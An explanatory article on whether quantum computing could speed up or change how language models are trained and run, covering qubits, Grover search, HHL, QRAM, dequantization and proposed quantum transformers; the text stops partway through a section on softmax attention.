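# Would quantum computers change how AI models are trained and run?

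## What a quantum computer does and what a language model computes

A quantum computer calculates with the states of quantum objects, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, while an ordinary ("classical") computer uses bits. Investors and founders often say quantum computers will drive the next advances in artificial intelligence. In October 2026 the bank strategist Haim Israel said in The Jerusalem Post's *Bank of America strategist* that "quantum is bringing AI to the next level", and a founder in Digital Journal's *Quantum could solve AI energy drain, says tech founder* (2026) proposed quantum computing as a solution to AI's heavy electricity use. Others fear combining the two technologies, including two commentators quoted in Congressional Quarterly's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), who saw a "potential to wreak havoc".

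These claims conflate whether quantum computers would speed up machine learning, whether engineers could move today's models onto them, and whether the result would be more dangerous than existing AI. These questions can have different answers, but all three depend on what a quantum computer does with its qubits and what a language model uses its arithmetic for.

### Qubits, gates and interference

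A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer. Its state is a weighted combination of 0 and 1, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The weights α and β, called amplitudes, are complex numbers that satisfy |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The measurement also leaves the qubit in the state it returned, so the original amplitudes are lost.

Before the measurement, the machine applies gates, each of which multiplies the list of amplitudes by a matrix that keeps their squared sizes adding up to 1. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two contributions to the same outcome can cancel, which physicists call interference. Real numbers, including negative ones, are enough for the full power of quantum computing, a point that *Euclidean correlations in combinatorial optimization problems* (2020) takes from earlier theory, so the examples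 here use only real numbers.

The Hadamard gate turns 0 into a combination with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and turns 1 into a combination with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. The textbook *An Introduction to Quantum Machine Learning for Engineers* (2022) uses the gate to show how a qubit differs from a random bit. If a bit is set to 0 or 1 at random and then passed through the gate, a measurement gives 0 half the time. A qubit whose amplitudes are both 1/√2 is indistinguishable from the random bit when measured directly. But if the qubit passes through the gate first, the two contributions to 1 cancel (½ − ½) and the two contributions to 0 add up (½ + ½), so the measurement gives 0 every time.

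Two qubits have four basis states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with an amplitude. In its smallest case, Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for searching an unsorted list, uses two qubits to find one marked entry among four. Suppose the marked entry is at binary position 10, and a circuit can check whether an entry is the marked one.

| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
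| Hadamard gate on each qubit | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| The check flips the sign of the marked entry | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| Reflection about the average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last step replaces each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of the four amplitudes. That average is ¼, so the amplitude of each unmarked entry becomes ½ − ½ = 0 and that of the marked entry becomes ½ + ½ = 1. The gates for this step are the same whichever entry is marked. A measurement is now certain to return 10, and the check has been used only once. A person opening entries one by one would need 2.25 looks on average.

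Two qubits can also be entangled, which means their joint state can't be described by describing each qubit separately. If 00 and 11 each have amplitude 1/√2 and 01 and 10 have amplitude zero, you can predict the result of measuring one qubit from the result of measuring the other. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* that a pair of matching socks reproduces the same results if both observers use only this one kind of measurement. The correlations exceed what any classical system can produce only when the observers choose among several kinds of measurement.

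### Why 2^n amplitudes do not store 2^n numbers

Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so n qubits have 2^n of them. Forty qubits have about 1.1 trillion amplitudes, roughly the number of parameters in a very large language model, but this does not mean that forty qubits could store the model.

Forty qubits could not store 1.1 trillion numbers in a form that would let someone read them all back. Measuring forty qubits returns forty bits, or five bytes. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that no measurement can reliably retrieve more than n classical bits from n qubits, a limit now called Holevo's bound. Even at one bit per amplitude, reading out all 1.1 trillion amplitudes would take at least 27 billion freshly prepared copies of the state.

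The no-cloning theorem rules out any device that copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state, so a quantum computer cannot make those copies from the one it has. *The Hidden Subgroup Problem* gives a short proof. Quantum operations preserve the overlap between two states, a number that is 1 for identical states and 0 for perfectly distinguishable ones. Copying both states would square the overlap, and only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. A device can therefore copy states from a set of perfectly distinguishable ones, such as plain 0 and plain 1, but not general combinations of them. An engineer who knows how to prepare a state can make it again, but only by repeating the whole preparation. Ordinary software, by contrast, copies intermediate results all the time with almost no extra work.

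Holevo's bound limits how much anyone can read out of the amplitudes, but some useful questions about a huge dataset have short answers, and the bound doesn't rule out using a quantum computer to find those answers.

### Why this is not "trying every answer at once"

A quantum algorithm works through a pattern of gates that cancels the wrong answers, and its designer has to find that pattern without knowing the right answer, as Aaronson explained in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*. In the third row of the table, the check has already acted on all four entries, but each still has a squared amplitude of ¼, so a measurement at that point returns a random entry. The popular explanation of quantum speed leaves out the cancellation and says that the computer puts its qubits into a combination of all possible answers, checks them all together and reads off the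 right one. Aaronson, in *Speaking Truth to Parallelism at Cornell*, called this view naïve and long debunked.

For an unsorted list, the cancelling is slow. Grover's algorithm needs a number of checks that grows with the square root of the list's length. For a million entries, it needs just under 800 checks, against an average of half a million for a classical search. No quantum algorithm can improve on the square root, a 1997 result described in the introduction to *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). The far larger speedups come from using structure in the problem. For instance, Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors large numbers by finding the period of a function that repeats.

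*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, November 2026) gives a general answer to how far this need for structure goes, with a proof that a non-public Anthropic model produced. The result concerns algorithms that answer yes or no about a string of bits, and it counts queries, the number of times an algorithm looks up part of the string. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, a classical one can estimate its probability of answering yes to within an error ε, on all but a fraction δ of strings, with at most (4T)^8 ε^−14 δ^−8 queries. The argument starts from an older result that this probability is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. The paper proves that every such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, depends noticeably on at least one bit. The classical algorithm reads that bit, fixes its value in the polynomial and repeats until the remaining polynomial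 is nearly constant.

So an exponential saving in queries on typical, patternless inputs is impossible for yes-or-no questions. But Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, stressed that the theorem bounds queries and leaves total computing time open. The analogous statement for search problems is false. Blanc and colleagues cite a search problem, due to Yamakawa and Zhandry, with an exponential gap even on random data. An eighth power also leaves room for large speedups short of exponential ones. The theorem rules out "try everything" as a general recipe, but human language is not random, and the theorem does not settle whether text or a model's weights have structure that a quantum algorithm can use.

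### Physical and logical qubits

Everything above assumes that nothing disturbs the qubits' amplitudes. In a real machine, a stray electric field or a little heat can record information about a qubit, which acts as an unplanned measurement. Physicists call this decoherence.

Engineers therefore distinguish physical qubits from logical qubits, which news reports often count together. A physical qubit is the actual atom or circuit. A logical qubit is encoded in several physical ones so that the machine can detect or correct errors. Aaronson estimated in an essay for Quanta Magazine that one logical qubit requires dozens or even thousands of physical ones. By that estimate, a machine with a thousand physical qubits might have a few dozen logical qubits or none.

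If the error rate per gate is below a certain threshold, error correction removes errors faster than it introduces them, and the computation can run as long as its user likes. This result is called the threshold theorem, and a machine that works this way is fault-tolerant. Traditionally, according to Huang and colleagues, running a program of C perfect gates with a total error of at most ε takes on the order of C log^c(C/ε) noisy gates, where c is a constant. The overhead per gate grows slowly with the length of the program, but it applies to every gate, so any quantum speedup must outweigh it before the user gains anything.

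### What a language model computes

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text with attention layers and feed-forward layers. These layers perform an enormous amount of simple arithmetic.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In a large model, each vector is a list of around ten thousand numbers. An attention layer then mixes information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices, which are grids of numbers set during training, to get three new vectors called the query, key and value. The layer then multiplies the token's query entry by entry with the key of each token up to that point and adds up the products to get one score per pair. It scales the scores and applies a function called softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides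 it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. The layer's output for the token is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these results. In "the bridge closed because it had cracked", this step can carry information from "bridge" into the vector for "it".

A feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A large model stacks dozens of pairs of attention and feed-forward layers. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again to produce the next token. Running a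 trained model to produce outputs is called inference. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, since each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition.

Training sets the weights. The program runs the model on existing text and measures its error, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the actual next token. It then computes the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the error changes with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers call this gradient descent. For each parameter and token, running the model forward takes about two operations and computing the gradient takes about four, so the usual estimate for training a model with N parameters on D tokens is 6ND operations.

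In 2024, David Wakeham, writing for the quantum software project PennyLane, applied the rule to OpenAI's GPT-4, using rumoured figures of 1.76 trillion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. The result is about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which would take a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second more than four thousand years. This total is too high if GPT-4 uses only part of its weights for each token, as many large models do, but its order of magnitude is still a fair indication of how much computation the training required.

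Most of this work consists of multiplying large matrices, which is easy to split into parallel calculations. Each entry of the product depends on only one row and one column, so a chip can compute thousands of entries at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do this, and AI companies link tens of thousands of them together. Wakeham puts GPT-4's training at 25,000 GPUs for three months. Gradient descent must take its steps one after another, but nearly everything within a step runs in parallel. A quantum computer would have to beat this hardware, so comparing it with a single processor overstates its advantage.

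### Time, memory and samples

"Better" can mean that a quantum computer needs less time, less memory or fewer samples, and a proof about one of these does not carry over to the others.

A quantum computer has an advantage in time if it reaches the answer in fewer steps. Theorists measure this advantage by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so it can't be given as a single multiple. The quantum machine is usually slower on small problems and faster only above some crossover size. Huang and colleagues add that virtually every claimed speedup of this kind rests on the unproven conjecture that quantum computers can efficiently solve some problems that classical ones cannot. The evidence is strong for factoring, because decades of well-funded effort have produced no fast classical method. For training language models, people often assume a speedup and then calculate from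 it. Wakeham does so openly in a post for PennyLane, estimating a training time of about three hours by taking the square root of GPT-4's operation count and assuming an ideal noise-free machine that runs a billion layers of gates a second. But the square root comes from Grover's search for a marked entry, and multiplying two matrices involves no such search.

Quantum computers may also save memory, because a few qubits can do some jobs for which a classical machine must store vastly more bits. Mathematicians have proved some cases without relying on any conjecture. Huang and colleagues describe one in which Alice holds a vector with 2^n entries and Bob must find out which of two perpendicular subspaces (slices of the whole space) contains it. Alice can send on the order of n qubits, whereas a classical message needs on the order of 2^(n/2) bits. This is consistent with Holevo's bound because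 Bob needs only a single yes or no. If he instead had to find how much two such vectors overlap, the quantum encoding would bring no advantage. Advantages of this type typically appear only when the data far exceed the available memory, and loading the data into the quantum machine can take substantial resources. A program that must read every item once also takes at least as long as the reading, however little it stores.

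Samples are the examples or experiments that a learner needs. Huang and colleagues report proofs that a machine with quantum sensors, quantum memory and a quantum processor can learn certain properties of physical systems from exponentially fewer experiments than a classical learner. The quantum machine stores the quantum states from several experiments and processes them together, while a classical learner has to measure each state as it arrives, which destroys the correlations between them. These proofs rest on the laws of physics, so they are more secure than most claims about computing time. But they apply to data that arrive as quantum states, whereas a language model learns from text, which any computer can store, copy and reread without changing it.

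## Proofs about speed: quantum linear algebra and the classical algorithms that answered it

The strongest mathematical case for a quantum speedup in machine learning on ordinary data, such as text, comes from linear algebra, the arithmetic of vectors and matrices. It began with *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008), which showed that a quantum computer can solve certain systems of equations exponentially faster than known classical methods, in a restricted sense of "solve". Many later proposals for quantum machine learning extend this algorithm, known as HHL, or use it as a component.

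### How the HHL algorithm works

A system of N linear equations has the form Ax = b, where A is a known N × N matrix, b is a known vector of N numbers and x is the vector to find. HHL takes b as a quantum state whose amplitudes are the entries of b, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Since n qubits have 2^n amplitudes, 30 qubits are enough for a billion entries. The algorithm also needs a procedure that returns the positions and values of the nonzero entries in any row of A. HHL outputs a second quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of x.

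For a symmetric matrix, the method relies on eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The matrix stretches each eigenvector by a factor called its eigenvalue, λ. Any b is a sum of eigenvectors, so solving the system means dividing each part of b by its eigenvalue. The quantum computer does this in four steps.

1. It applies e^(iAt), an operation built from A that rotates each eigenvector's amplitude at a speed set by its eigenvalue. A routine called phase estimation turns these speeds into numbers and writes each eigenvalue into a second group of qubits, next to its eigenvector.
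2. It rotates one extra qubit so that the amplitude for 1 is C/λ, where C is a constant small enough to keep C/λ from exceeding 1.
3. It runs phase estimation backwards, which clears the second group of qubits.
4. It measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining qubits hold the state for x. If it is 0, the attempt has failed.

Suppose b is an equal mixture of two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and ½, and C = ½. The extra qubit gets amplitude ½ for the first eigenvector and 1 for the second. The attempt succeeds with probability ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = 5/8. The amplitudes of the two eigenvectors in the resulting state are then in the ratio 1 to 2, which is the correct result of dividing equal amplitudes by 1 and ½.

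The running time grows as log(N) s²κ²/ε, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in a row, ε is the error and κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The time grows with log N rather than N because the algorithm works on groups of about log N qubits and never writes out A, b or x. A standard classical method, conjugate gradients, takes about N s √κ log(1/ε) steps when all the eigenvalues are positive.

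Harrow and colleagues also proved that any quantum computation on n qubits can be rewritten as a sparse system of roughly 2^n equations. A classical algorithm that matched HHL on every system could therefore simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which most theorists believe is impossible. So the speedup is very probably real for some systems. But the systems this construction produces are extremely artificial, and the speedup arguably comes from the quantum algorithm they encode.

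### Aaronson's four conditions

In *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* (2015), Aaronson set out four conditions for a useful speedup from HHL. Failing to meet any one of them can eliminate the exponential gain.

The first is that the computer can load b quickly. If the number of loading steps grows as a power of N, loading alone removes the exponential speedup. The second is that it can apply e^(iAt) quickly, which usually means that A is sparse and that a quantum-readable memory lists its nonzero entries. The third is that the condition number, κ, is small. If κ grows as a power of N, so does the running time.

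The fourth condition concerns the output. Measuring the final state gives one random index, with probability proportional to the squared entry of x at that position. Repeated runs can reveal a few very large entries or an overall property of x. For instance, *Quantum algorithms* (2015) mentions testing whether two sets of equations have the same solution. But learning one particular entry generally takes about N runs.

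Suppose a system has a billion equations, ten nonzero entries per row and a condition number of 10, and we accept an error of 0.01. If we ignore constant factors, HHL takes 30 × 10² × 10² / 0.01 = 30 million steps, and conjugate gradients take about 150 billion. However, b has a billion entries and A has ten billion nonzero ones, so writing each of them into memory once takes 11 billion steps, over 350 times as many as HHL itself. The total is still below the classical one, but it now doubles whenever N doubles, like the classical total. Reading out the answer takes even longer. To learn all of x, the user must run HHL at least a billion times, for a total of 3 × 10^16 steps, about 200,000 times as many as conjugate gradients need to produce the same answer.

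Some problems don't require loading data from memory, because a short formula generates it. Aaronson knew of one application worked out from start to finish, a calculation by Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse of how smooth objects scatter electromagnetic waves. The computer can calculate A and b as it goes, and the user wants only a few properties of the solution. Even so, the three researchers could not rule out an equally fast classical algorithm for the restricted problem. Text, images and trained weights have no such formula, so they have to be loaded from memory.

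### QRAM and block encoding

Most of these algorithms assume a quantum random access memory, or QRAM. *QRAM* (Jaques and Rattew, 2023) defines it by a single operation that turns |i⟩|0⟩ into |i⟩|T_i⟩, where i is an address and T_i is the entry stored there. If the address qubits are in a superposition of all N addresses, one query produces a superposition of all N pairs of address and entry.

Newer algorithms generally use QRAM to build a block encoding of the matrix. A quantum gate must keep the sum of the squared amplitudes at 1, and most matrices do not. A block encoding places a scaled-down copy of the matrix in the top-left corner of a larger matrix that is a valid gate. For example, the number 0.6, treated as a 1×1 matrix, is the top-left corner of the gate with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Applying this gate to a qubit in state 0 gives state 0 an amplitude of 0.6. A measurement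 then returns 0 with probability 0.36, which means the multiplication by 0.6 has worked.

For a dense matrix stored in QRAM, the usual scaling factor is the Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A larger factor reduces the amplitude for success, so the algorithm must use the encoding more times.

QRAM is difficult to build because a query in superposition has to reach every stored entry, whereas a classical memory chip can send a request along one path to one cell. In the leading quantum design, the bucket brigade, the address qubits set switches in a binary tree, and a memory with N entries needs N − 1 switches. The tree is about log N levels deep, so a query can be fast, but the hardware grows in proportion to the data.

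Fault tolerance multiplies that hardware, since each switch then consists of several physical qubits. In *Fault tolerant resource estimation of quantum random-access memories*, Di Matteo, Gheorghiu and Mosca (2019) note that the memory is the bottleneck in some algorithms. *Error-Corrected QRAM Queries with One-Fault-Tolerant CSWAP Gates* (2026) proposes an encoded version of the switch's basic gate that needs fewer resources and withstands a single fault. This permits a larger memory at a given accuracy, but the number of switches still grows with N.

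Error correction also requires classical processors, roughly in proportion to the number of logical qubits. Jaques and Rattew consider what these processors could achieve if they worked on the problem directly. In a broad class of matrix problems, a quantum computer needs on the order of k queries to QRAM, and a classical algorithm needs k matrix-vector multiplications. With about one processor per stored entry, each multiplication takes roughly as long as a query. The quantum advantage then disappears, except perhaps for sparse matrices large enough that wiring slows the classical processors but too small for signal delays to matter.

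This argument would not apply to a "passive" QRAM, which would route each query without outside control. But a passive QRAM could not correct errors as they occurred, so each component would need an error rate of about 1/N or less. Jaques and Rattew think existing designs are unlikely to produce a passive QRAM that scales and uses few resources. They do see uses for small QRAMs, of about 2^15 to 2^25 bits, in factoring and chemistry, where researchers already count all the resources each query uses. A 2026 method called quantum oracle sketching does not need a stored copy of the data, but its proven advantage is in memory, not speed.

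### A recommendation system and its classical rival

Kerenidis and Prakash (2016), in *Quantum Recommendation Systems*, found an application that seemed to meet all of Aaronson's conditions. An online shop might have 100 million customers and a million products. A table of how much each customer likes each product would have one row per customer, but the shop knows only some of the scores. If customers fall into a small number k of types, the table is close to a matrix of rank k, in which every row is a mixture of k basic patterns of taste.

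The quantum algorithm loads one customer's known scores as a quantum state, projects it onto the strongest patterns and measures it. The measurement gives one product that is likely to have a high score, which is all the shop needs, so there is no long output to read. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in k and in the logarithm of the table's size, whereas known classical methods took time polynomial in the size itself. Kerenidis and Prakash also specified a data structure for the scores that would let the computer load each row quickly.

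Preskill's *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018) called the quantum algorithm for recommendation systems a significant speedup for a real application, but warned that nobody had a convincing argument that a classical computer could not match it. Ewin Tang tried to prove that none could, but instead found a classical algorithm that does the same job and is only polynomially slower than the quantum one (*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, 2018).

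Huang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle. Alice has a quantum computer and Bob has a classical one. Both have to estimate the inner product of two unit vectors x and y, which is the sum of x_i y_i over all 2^n entries. Alice can load each vector into n qubits and finish in time polynomial in n. Bob seems to need all 2^n entries.

Bob can use importance sampling, picking entries at random but favouring the large ones. He picks position i with probability x_i² and records the ratio y_i/x_i. The average of this ratio is the sum of x_i² × (y_i/x_i), which simplifies to the sum of x_i y_i, the inner product he wants. If x = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (0.8, 0.6), he picks the first position 36% of the time and records 1.333, and picks the second 64% of the time and records 0.75. The average is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, the correct answer. The variance of the ratio is at most 1, however long the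 vectors are, so 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.01 or less.

To pick positions with the right probabilities, Bob stores the squares of the entries as the leaves of a binary tree, where each higher node holds the sum of the leaves below it. He then draws a random number and uses it to choose a path down the tree, which takes about 30 comparisons for a billion entries. Building the tree takes time proportional to the length of the vector, but so does filling Alice's QRAM.

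Aaronson had made a similar observation about inner products in 2015. He also noted that the classical method is somewhat slower, because to reach an error of ε it needs about 1/ε² samples, while the quantum method needs about 1/ε steps.

Kerenidis and Prakash had designed a tree of this kind to load their quantum states, and Tang realised that a classical computer could sample from the same tree. Tang's algorithm samples a small set of rows, finds their main patterns and uses those patterns to sample a product for the customer, without writing out a full row. Finding a classical algorithm that removes a claimed exponential quantum speedup is now called dequantization.

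The first version of Tang's algorithm was not practical. One factor in its running time grows as the twelfth power of the number of customer types, which comes to a trillion for ten types. Tang suspected that the true exponents were much smaller. Tang also proposed that anyone who assumes fast data loading for a quantum algorithm should compare that algorithm with classical ones that can sample the data quickly.

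Tang soon dequantized a quantum algorithm for principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset, and later work did the same for linear systems of low rank. These results did not dequantize HHL itself, because the sampling methods they use become slow when a matrix has high rank.

### The fourth-power gap

Dequantization left a polynomial gap between quantum and classical algorithms. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) determined the worst-case size of that gap in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*. They express it in terms of the normalized Frobenius norm, ρ = ‖A‖_F/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix A can stretch a vector. Roughly, ρ² counts the directions in which A stretches strongly. ρ² is 1 for any rank-1 matrix and N for the N × N identity matrix, which leaves every vector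 unchanged.

The task is to output one position in the solution x, with probability proportional to the square of the entry at that position. The classical algorithm may look up entries of A and sample its rows, columns and entries with probability proportional to their squared sizes. The quantum algorithm may do the same in superposition. With the condition number and the error fixed, quantum algorithms need about ρ queries. The best classical algorithms needed about ρ⁴, but earlier proofs had shown only that some problems require about ρ² classical queries. Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that for some matrices every classical algorithm of this kind needs at least on the order of ρ⁴/log ρ queries, so the existing algorithms use almost as few as possible.

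For ρ = 100, that means about 100 quantum queries against about 100 million classical ones. These figures leave out constant factors, and including the logarithm lowers the classical minimum to about 20 million. The hard matrices have on the order of ρ² rows, here 10,000, and so about 100 million entries. A classical algorithm can therefore do little better than read the entire matrix.

The proof uses matrices in which a large block of entries has known sizes but unknown signs. Sampling by size reveals nothing about the signs, and each classical query reveals at most one. Much of the solution consists of sums over all the signs, each sum with its own pattern of additions and subtractions. A classical algorithm that has read only a small share of the signs can hardly determine which sums are large. A quantum computer can apply all the signs to a superposition in one query, and Hadamard gates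 then combine them into the sums through interference. Aaronson suggested in 2015 that a transform of this general kind could defeat classical sampling.

The same gap exists for least squares and ridge regression (two standard ways to fit a model to data), powers and square roots of matrices, and sampling from the top principal component.

The researchers posed the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the main lower bound. The researchers then used that model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to extend the result and draft much of the text. The models' first proofs were hard even for experts to follow, so the researchers spent much of their effort rewriting them. They also verified the results independently.

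The theorem concerns worst-case matrices, and matrices from real data may be much easier. It also applies only when the allowed error is small. In one example with a condition number of at most 10.5, the output probabilities must be within about 1% of the correct ones. The paper leaves open whether the tasks become easier for classical computers when larger errors are acceptable. The theorem also doesn't cover estimating a single number, such as the largest eigenvalue, or multiplying a matrix by a vector, which is the main operation in a neural network.

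The theorem also counts queries rather than running time, and leaves out the work of building the data structures for both computers. In the example with ρ = 100, each of the quantum computer's 100 queries would go to a QRAM with about 100 million entries. If that QRAM needs active control, Jaques and Rattew's argument applies too, because the processors controlling it could read the whole matrix in parallel.

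### Grover search and the quadratic gain

The quantum algorithm needs ρ queries because it uses the same mechanism as Grover's search. In a list of N entries, the marked entry starts with amplitude 1/√N, which we can write as sin θ. Each round of the search adds 2θ to the angle, so the amplitude after k rounds is sin((2k + 1)θ). With four entries, θ is 30°, and one round brings the angle to 90° and the amplitude to 1. In a long list, each round turns the state by only about 2/√N radians, so the number of rounds needed grows as √N.

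Amplitude amplification extends this to any quantum procedure that succeeds with a small probability p. It needs about 1/√p repetitions, while retrying without it needs about 1/p. The last step of HHL can have a success probability as low as about 1/κ², and amplitude amplification reduces the number of repetitions from about κ² to about κ.

Grover's search has limited use in machine learning. If the list consists of stored data, loading it takes N steps, and a classical computer could check each entry as it reads it. The speedup remains if the quantum computer can generate the candidates itself. In principle, it could search through every possible setting of a neural network's weights, but even a tiny network with 1,000 one-bit weights has 2^1000 settings, and a quantum search would still need about 2^500 checks. Gradient descent is far faster because it uses the slope of the error to decide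 how to change the weights. The overhead of error correction is also more likely to cancel a quadratic speedup than a larger one.

### Using HHL to train neural networks

Two proposals apply HHL directly to training. One, *A quantum algorithm for training wide and deep classical neural networks* (Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd, 2021), uses the fact that a very wide network trained by gradient descent behaves almost like a linear model. Predicting the label of a new example then only requires solving Kv = y and taking the inner product of v with a vector k. Here y lists the labels of the n training examples, K is an n × n matrix of similarities between them, and k lists their similarities to the new example. The quantum algorithm does this in time that grows as log n.

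As the network gets deeper, K approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, so its condition number κ approaches 1. Zlokapa and colleagues can then make K sparse by setting all but about log n entries in each row to zero, with an error of about 1/n.

The other conditions remain. The training data must already be in QRAM. Loading it takes on the order of n steps, but many networks can then use the same copy. The inner product must also be large enough to measure in a few runs, which depends on the data. Zlokapa and colleagues checked this condition numerically for pairs of handwritten digits, with up to 512 training images. Their proof covers only very wide, fully connected networks that sort examples into two classes. The algorithm returns one prediction at a time and does not produce trained weights.

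Part of this proposal also has a classical answer. In the simplest version, K becomes a multiple of the identity, and the prediction is the sign of the inner product of k and y. Bob's method can find that sign by averaging over randomly chosen training examples, and it needs about as many examples as the quantum computer needs measurements. The more accurate version keeps some of the off-diagonal entries of K, and the matrix has full rank, so Tang's low-rank method does not apply. But a sparse matrix so close to the identity is easy to invert classically, because each entry of v depends almost entirely on a few labels.

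*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a quantum algorithm for gradient descent itself. The steps of gradient descent are not linear, because the change in each weight depends on products of weights, so the algorithm treats those products as additional unknowns. For instance, if a weight u changes by an amount proportional to u², introducing v = u² makes the rule for u linear. The rule for v then involves u³ and u⁴, which need new variables of their own, so the method has to cut off the chain at some point. The result is one large linear system that covers all T training steps, which a version of HHL solves. For a network with n parameters, the running time grows as T or T² times a power of log n.

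This result holds only if the network and its weights are sparse, the learning rate is small, and training is dissipative, meaning that small errors shrink from one step to the next. The user also needs an explicit formula for the gradient descent steps, which may be hard to obtain for a complicated network.

Liu and colleagues tested the conditions on classical computers with image-recognition networks. They trained a network of 7 million parameters in the ordinary way, kept the largest 10% of its weights and continued training. Their estimate of the error fell at first and then grew exponentially. To control it, they propose reading out the weights every 100 steps and reloading them, which resets the error but reduces the network's accuracy. They examined a network of 103 million parameters only at the starting point, where training looked similarly dissipative. They did not test a language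 model.

Reading the output is still a problem. Ten percent of 7 million weights is 700,000 numbers, which the computer has to read and reload every 100 steps. If the share stays at 10%, this work grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the exponential gain is lost. To keep that gain, the number of remaining weights would have to grow far more slowly than the network.

The method also leaves the initial training of the full network to classical computers. Liu and colleagues do not guarantee that it beats every classical alternative, but they argue that dequantization is unlikely because a fast classical algorithm for all dissipative equations of this type could simulate any quantum computer. As with HHL, however, this shows only that some of these equations are hard for classical computers, and those that describe a pruned neural network may not be among them.

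## Why a transformer cannot simply be moved to a quantum computer

A GPU runs a transformer as a long chain of small steps and saves the numbers from each step for later ones. Quantum gates can do some of this arithmetic, but they are linear, so they can't exponentiate amplitudes or set negative ones to zero. They also preserve the length of the vector of amplitudes, while most weight matrices change the length of the vectors they multiply. No device can copy an unknown quantum state partway through the calculation, and measuring the state to save its numbers destroys it.

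In *Quantum linear algebra is all you need for Transformer architectures*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) designed a quantum substitute for each step of a transformer layer. They assume a fault-tolerant machine, a model already trained on a classical computer, and a user who wants only the next token. They also assume block encodings of the text and of every weight matrix, which usually require QRAM for ordinary data. Below, N is the number of tokens in the text and d is the number of entries in each token's vector, about 10,000 in a large model.

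### Embedding

The GPU looks up a d-dimensional vector for each of the text's N tokens, which produces an N × d grid of numbers. According to PennyLane, most proposed quantum transformers need at least one qubit for each of the d dimensions. That means about 10,000 error-corrected qubits, however few other parameters the model has. Shorter vectors would need fewer qubits but would make the model considerably worse.

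Amplitude encoding needs only 14 qubits to hold one token's vector of 16,384 numbers, because 14 qubits have 2^14, or 16,384, amplitudes. But loading the vector takes many layers of gates or many extra qubits. Guo, Yu and colleagues cite two ways to load M numbers into amplitudes. One uses a circuit with about M/log M layers of gates, and the other uses about log M layers and on the order of M extra qubits. If we ignore constant factors, one token's vector takes either about 1,200 layers of gates or about 16,000 extra qubits.

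Reading the vector out is harder still, because each run of the circuit returns only one position. Estimating all d entries to within δ takes on the order of log(d)/δ² runs. In a vector of length 1 with 10,000 entries, a typical entry is about 0.01. Estimating the entries to within a tenth of that, 0.001, would take about nine million runs.

### Queries, keys and values

The GPU next multiplies the grid by three weight matrices, which takes on the order of Nd² operations. A quantum computer can use block encodings to do the same multiplication on scaled-down copies of the matrices. When it applies two block encodings in a row, their scaling factors multiply. If the factors for the text and the weights are α_s and α_w, the table that compares every query with every key is divided by α_s²α_w².

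A classical transformer divides these scores by √d before it applies softmax. Guo, Yu and colleagues leave them divided by α_s²α_w² instead, arguing that √d was itself a heuristic choice. This limits how strongly attention can focus on one token. Every entry of a block-encoded matrix lies between −1 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1/e and e, and no token can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as much attention as another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, any one token could get at most about 0.7% of the attention.

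Trained models often concentrate their attention on a few tokens, so weights trained with the usual scaling would produce different outputs in this construction. Restoring the usual scaling within it would require a much steeper exponential, and the number of repetitions can grow exponentially with the steepness.

### Softmax attention

The quantum version replaces the exponential in softmax with a polynomial, 1 + x + x²/2 and so on. To square each entry of a matrix, the computer runs two copies of the matrix's block encoding side by side, which produces the product of every pair of entries. A few gates then select the products of each entry with itself, so 0.6 becomes 0.36. This doesn't violate the no-cloning theorem, because the engineer builds the circuit twice and never copies its output. A polynomial with ℓ terms takes on the order of ℓ² uses of the block encoding.

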